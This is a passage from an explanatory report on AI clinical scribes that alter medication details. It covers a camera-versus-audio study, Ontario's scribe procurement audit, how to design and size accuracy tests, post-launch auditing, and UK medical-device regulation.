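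An outdated or wrong record is harder to deal with, because software copies the error exactly and may even put a mark beside it. Copying also removes the small chance that a model would write the right dose by accident. Showing when a clinician last confirmed each entry would at least help readers judge how much to trust it.

### A scribe that sees the medicine package

Some values appear only on a box in the patient's hand, not in the conversation or the record. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (Menz, Scarfo and colleagues, 2026), ten pharmacists used camera glasses to record simulated interviews about patients' medicines. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a medication history from each of 100 recordings, once from the video with sound and once from the sound alone. Pharmacists had prepared the correct answers for all 2,160 data points.

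| | Video and sound | Sound alone |
|---|---|---|
| Patient details correct | 96% | 91% |
| Drug name correct | 98% | 80% |
| Strength and form correct | 97% | 28% |
| Directions correct | 99% | 91% |
| Reason for the drug correct | 99% | 99% |
| Clinical notes correct | 98% | 99% |
| All data points correct | 98% | 81% |
| Wrong content | 36 | 52 |
| Omissions | 10 | 358 |

Video almost eliminated omissions, but the difference in wrong content could be due to chance. The video version still made 46 errors. It recorded one 145 mg drug as 160 mg, changed a combination of dutasteride and tamsulosin to solifenacin and tamsulosin, and turned "when required" into "one or two tablets at night". Of the 1,116 drug names, strengths and directions, 18 had wrong content.

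In this design, the model reads the label and then writes the value itself, so the value is not copied directly. Scanning the barcode would identify the product without relying on the model to read and write it, although the patient's directions would still have to come from the label or the conversation. Real clinics would be harder than the test, which used new labels, good lighting and mostly common drugs, with every package present. The researchers had refined the instructions for video but not for sound alone, which probably widened the gap between the two.

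### Leaving a marked blank

Menz and colleagues counted an omission when the scribe marked a value as missing that the video contained. Many of the 358 omissions the scribe made from audio alone were probably the right response, since nobody had read the strength aloud. A pharmacist who sees a blank strength can look at the box, but has little reason to look if the model has guessed a plausible one.

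A blank field is useful when it includes the reason and a place to look, such as "allergy unclear, recording at 6:42". A note like that instead of the invented aspirin allergy in Fox's census would have prompted the doctor to ask again.

It is hard to tell when a value is unclear, because a model can be confident and wrong, as the trained model was in the pharmacy study. MEDIC's rules are more dependable because they check for concrete problems, such as a missing frequency or two different doses. A scribe could also leave a blank when two speech recognisers disagree, but this would not help if both misheard the dose the same way.

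*A Multi-Agent Pipeline for Source-Grounded Synthetic Note Generation from Longitudinal Structured EHR* (2026) applies the idea to whole documents. Its software scores each synthetic note for accuracy, completeness, structure and serious hallucinations, and returns nothing if no draft passes. That suits producing artificial data, but a doctor using it would lose a whole draft over one unclear dose.

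Blanks also take time to fill. Suppose a doctor writes 20 notes a day with 20 critical values in each, and needs 15 seconds per blank. If the scribe leaves 2% of values blank, the doctor has eight to fill, which takes two minutes. At the 17% omission rate from sound alone, the doctor would have about 66 to fill, which would take more than 16 minutes.

Doctors can also overlook blanks, as Zhou and colleagues found in signed dictated notes. Software could refuse a signature until the doctor has dealt with each one. But a doctor in a hurry might then type a guess to get past the screen, so "not known" should be as quick to enter as a number.

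## How should a system be tested before purchase and during use?

Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's procurement agency, approved 20 AI scribes for doctors and clinics to buy from April 2025. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026), the agency approved them after collecting evidence that most of them got a drug wrong.

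Supply Ontario sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The bidders ran them through their own software and returned the notes, which medical professionals from two health organisations checked for errors. Twelve of the 20 approved AI scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine invented content, such as a referral for therapy or the statement "no masses found". Seventeen missed key details about a patient's mental health in at least one recording.

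The figure of 12 out of 20 counts products, not drug names. All the scribes heard the same two consultations, so one difficult name could have caused most of the errors. The audit doesn't name the drugs or give the number of drugs mentioned, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it.

The scoring gave these errors little influence on the outcome. This table shows some of the criteria:

| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average for approved vendors |
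|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Note format, including several speakers | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Accuracy of notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| Controls against bias | 10 | 2% | 6 |
| All criteria | 530 | 100% | 405 |

A vendor needed 371 points in total to pass, and accuracy had no minimum score. The average approved vendor scored 405 points and would still have passed with a zero for accuracy.

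The vendors also generated the notes offline rather than in a live demonstration. They signed a statement that the notes were unedited, but a vendor could have processed a recording several times and submitted the best note. If a scribe got a drug wrong in half its attempts, a vendor that ran it three times would have at least one correct note to submit seven times out of eight.

After buying a scribe, doctors were supposed to review its notes under the guidelines, but they did not have to confirm in the software that they had done so. The auditor recommended adding this step, and Supply Ontario agreed to study whether it was feasible. A confirmation would show who accepted the note, but not whether they had read it.

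Supply Ontario rejected the recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight, arguing that its mandatory first-stage requirements also covered them. It agreed to set minimum scores in future. Minimum scores matter more than weights, because even if accuracy had carried 20% of the points, a vendor that earned no accuracy points could have scored up to 424 and passed. However, in its reply, Supply Ontario mentioned minimum scores for security and privacy, not for accuracy.

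*Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026) reports two main objections from critics of the audit. Will Falk, a Toronto consultant, said that the tests used 2024 products and that newer ones are better. He also argued that every serious deployment assumes clinicians will review the notes.

The first objection is fair, since the results can't show how often the same products make errors in 2026. But Fox and colleagues found wrong drugs in notes they collected that summer, and newer software doesn't fix a scoring system that ignores accuracy. Despite the second objection, the buyer still needs to know how many errors it is asking doctors to catch, especially as studies suggest doctors miss many of them.

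### What to put in the recordings

A buyer should script situations in which scribes are likely to fail, write down the correct answers, and have actors perform the scripts. The examples below are invented.

| What to plant | What the recording contains | Error to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Confusable drug name | "Carry on with the hydralazine" | Hydroxyzine |
| Similar-sounding numbers | "Fifteen milligrams" | 50 mg |
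| Decimal | "Nought point five milligrams" | 5 mg |
| Change of unit | "A hundred micrograms, so 0.1 of a milligram" | 100 mg |
| Retracted order | "Let's try 50. No, stay on 25" | 50 mg, or both doses |
| Unusual but intended dose | "Only half a tablet, because of your kidneys" | The usual dose |
| Another person's value | "My husband takes 10 milligrams" | 10 mg as the patient's dose |
| Inaudible answer | A cough over the reply about allergies | Any definite allergy |

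These recordings are deliberately difficult, so a scribe will probably make more errors on them than in a clinic. They are good for comparing products, but to estimate the ordinary error rate, the buyer needs a second set that reflects its own mix of consultations.

Several people with different accents should read each script, both in quiet and with realistic background noise. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists regional accents, speech disorders, English as a second language and microphone position as factors that can affect results. A temporary change in someone's voice may matter too. Shelley Spence, Ontario's auditor general, told reporters that she had asked her doctor to check a scribe's transcript because her voice was different from usual.

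The buyer should play the recordings aloud to the product's own app instead of sending the vendor an audio file. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports experts' concern that some products save storage by discarding sound they treat as unimportant before transcribing it. A test that bypasses the app could miss any errors this causes. The buyer should also use unpublished recordings and run the test live. Each recording should be played a few times, because a language model can write different notes from the same input.

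### How to score the notes

Reviewers should count errors per critical value, not per note, with separate totals for doses, drug names and test results. The buyer should set the rule for what counts as an error before anyone sees the notes, because the choice of rule can change the measured error rate severalfold.

Reviewers should also weight errors by severity, and the buyer could reject any scribe that makes a potentially fatal error on a clearly audible instruction.

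The buyer also needs a human baseline. Several clinicians should write notes on the same consultations in their usual way and time, and reviewers should mark all the notes, including the scribe's, without knowing who or what wrote them. Wrong values give the fairest comparison, because clinicians often leave details out on purpose and counting every omission against them would make the scribe look better than it is.

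A short pilot in real clinics can then reveal problems that the scripts didn't cover. Taylor and colleagues designed a rating form for this purpose that took physicians a median of 38 seconds to complete. They asked each physician to rate 20 drafts, but despite repeated reminders the median physician rated only 11. The physicians were also volunteers, so they may have been keener on the software than their colleagues. Without recordings, such a pilot can't reliably measure how often a scribe changes a dose.

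### How many values to check

Suppose a scribe alters each critical value with the same probability *p*, and the errors are independent. The chance of finding no errors in *n* values is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

An error-free test does not prove that *p* is zero. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which an error-free test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

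*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

A buyer therefore needs to check about 3,000 values and find no errors to support a claim that a scribe alters fewer than 1 value in 1,000. The table assumes 20 critical values per note.

| Values checked, all correct | Notes | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 14% |
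| 200 | 10 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 150 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 1,500 | 0.01% |

If Ontario's two recordings contained 20 critical values in total, a scribe that got all 20 right could still alter about one such value in seven on average.

A system that makes one error can still meet the target, but the buyer then needs about 4,750 values to support the same claim, or about 6,300 if there are two errors. The buyer should choose the number of values in advance, because a vendor allowed to keep adding recordings until the result looks good is more likely to pass by luck.

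The error-free test can also reject good products. A scribe that alters only 1 value in 10,000 has a 26% chance of failing, because it may make at least one error in 3,000 values. If the buyer checks 4,750 values and allows one error, the same scribe has a 92% chance of passing.

Most current scribes would probably fail either test. The audits suggest that scribes alter between 1 value in 700 and 1 in 100, which would produce about 4 to 30 errors in 3,000 values. A buyer may therefore have to accept an easier target, such as a scribe that does at least as well as the buyer's own clinicians.

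The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, although they tend to cluster within notes. The usual correction multiplies the sample by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

where *m* is the number of values per note and *r* is the correlation between errors in the same note. With 20 values per note and an assumed correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so the buyer needs about 5,850 values from 290 notes. Having five actors read one script doesn't produce five independent tests either, because all five versions contain the same drug names.

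Comparing two products can take even more values. If one scribe alters 0.5% of ordinary values and another 0.25%, a test needs about 9,400 values per product to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Planting difficult values in the test reduces the number needed. If the same scribes got 10% and 5% of the difficult values wrong, about 430 per product would be enough.

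### Checking notes after launch

Most hospitals already audit their notes, but usually to check whether each entry has a date, an author and a plan. Fairweather (2026), in *Who audits the AI scribe?*, argues that such an audit will pass a fluent note that contains an invented finding. He cites local customs of checking five to ten records per clinician a year, and a 2011 guide from the Royal College of Physicians that uses ten sets of notes as its example.

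Ten notes are too few to find rare errors. If 2% of signed notes contain a wrong value, an audit of ten has an 18% chance of including at least one. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 150 notes, which a practice with 15 clinicians could collect by pooling ten from each. The pooled sample gives a better estimate of the scribe's performance, but it is little help in judging how well any one clinician checks the notes.

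The auditor has to compare each note with its recording, if the recording still exists. According to Fairweather, guidance in England allows organisations to keep recordings to monitor safety and accuracy. The software could choose a random sample of visits and keep only those recordings, with their drafts and signed notes, until the audit is complete. Patients should know about this. The auditor can then measure the scribe's errors by comparing the draft with the recording, and see which ones the doctor corrected by comparing the draft with the signed note.

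Vendors update their products, so a good result in January may not apply to the version doctors use in June. A hospital should rerun its planted recordings before accepting each update, and after changing the note template or the model's instructions. It should replace some recordings each time so that vendors can't tune the software to them. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter sent jointly with the UK medicines regulator, tells health service boards to secure contractual rights to monitor performance and manage changes, including updates to the AI model.

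Incident reports add cases that audits miss, but providers file few of them. According to Patient Safety Learning, data obtained by the Health Service Journal showed that the regulator received only five reports about these tools through its Yellow Card scheme in 12 months. Experts told the journal that many providers didn't know about the scheme or were too busy to use it. In August 2026 England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body opened an investigation into AI scribes in hospitals. HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026) quotes the body's concern that the routes for reporting AI incidents are not yet mature.

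A useful error report would include the original and altered values, the product's version number and the recording. Staff would need to save the recording before the system deletes it. If the number of reports falls, the scribe may have improved or staff may have stopped reporting, so hospitals should compare the number with the audits.

### Are AI scribes medical devices in the UK?

Sources disagree on whether AI scribes are regulated as medical devices, mainly because they describe the position at different times. Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)* traces the uncertainty to ambiguous guidance issued in February 2025 by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Another law firm, Burges Salmon, understood the MHRA to treat software as a device if it summarised consultations for the patient's record. The Ontario audit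 also reports that scribes in the English health service must be registered as low-risk Class I devices.

The MHRA clarified its position on 29 July 2026 in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026). That position depends on the product's intended purpose, which the MHRA judges from the manufacturer's instructions, labels and advertising.

| Product | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes or summarises a visit for a clinician to review | No |
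| Drafts a discharge summary from the record for a clinician to review | No |
| Offers suggested diagnoses or treatments, even as an option | Yes |
| Only summarises, but the maker advertises that it guides diagnosis | Yes |
| Saves notes without review and orders tests by itself | Yes |

An AI scribe that only drafts notes for review is not a medical device in Great Britain. Northern Ireland follows European Union rules. If the scribe invents a drug in a note, that does not by itself change the product's status, because the MHRA does not treat an unintended output as a new purpose.

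NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*, a notice dated the same day as the MHRA guidance, still requires suppliers to hold Class I accreditation. Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS* likewise says suppliers will generally need to register a device to be listed. But NHS England's guidance for buyers calls for registration only where it applies. The MHRA regulates medical devices, so its guidance is the better authority on legal status, and the notice's requirement appears to be an out-of-date purchasing condition.

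According to BMJ Group, the decision not to class ordinary scribes as medical devices dismayed doctors and patient advocates, who argue that it leaves clinicians to judge products they aren't trained to assess. The technology industry's trade body, techUK, welcomed the clarity the decision gave (*Ambient voice technology regulation*, 2026). Device status would not necessarily have led to independent accuracy tests, because only devices in Class IIa and above need certification by an outside body. But it would have required manufacturers to monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents, which device law does not require of makers of ordinary scribes.

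### What buyers have to do

NHS organisations in England still have several obligations under NHS England's guidance, whether or not the scribe is a device:

- Appoint a clinical safety officer and complete the safety standard DCB0160, which includes a log of hazards and a monitoring plan.
- Check that the supplier has completed the matching standard for manufacturers, DCB0129.
- Assess the risks to patients' data.
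- Make users review and approve every output before anyone acts on it.
- Audit notes regularly, and collect monitoring data independently of the supplier.
- Limit pilots to four months.

Staff should report safety concerns through local systems that feed a national database, and concerns about medical devices through Yellow Card as well.

Buyers can start with NHS England's register of suppliers, but a listing does not prove that a product is accurate. The Pharmaceutical Journal reported that the register opened in January 2026 with 19 suppliers, and NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* later listed 30. Suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete. Local organisations remain responsible for deciding whether a product is safe enough to use.

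Many hospital trusts may struggle to test these systems themselves. HSSIB's *NHS hospitals shouldering digital prescribing safety risks* found that many lacked the resources or skills to assess the risks of electronic prescribing systems, and an AI scribe's errors are at least as hard to find. A shared national test of each registered product would save trusts from repeating the same work, though they would still need to monitor its use in their own clinics.

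The current rules do not set a testing method. Fairweather notes that nobody specifies how many AI-drafted notes to check, how often, against what, or what error rate is acceptable. He reports that NHS England has drafted 15 measures for suppliers, including hallucination and omission rates, but describes them as initial. In *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, NHS England says it will provide more guidance on evaluation and monitoring during 2026 and 2027.

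Device regulation may change too. Robinson (2026) reports in *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* that a national commission set out a future framework in September 2026, and that the government accepted all 44 of its recommendations the following month.

The FDA was still working on its approach to generative AI. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* describes US and UK regulators discussing more suitable frameworks at a conference in October 2026. A US hospital can write a limit on altered doses into its contract, along with the right to repeat the test after each update.
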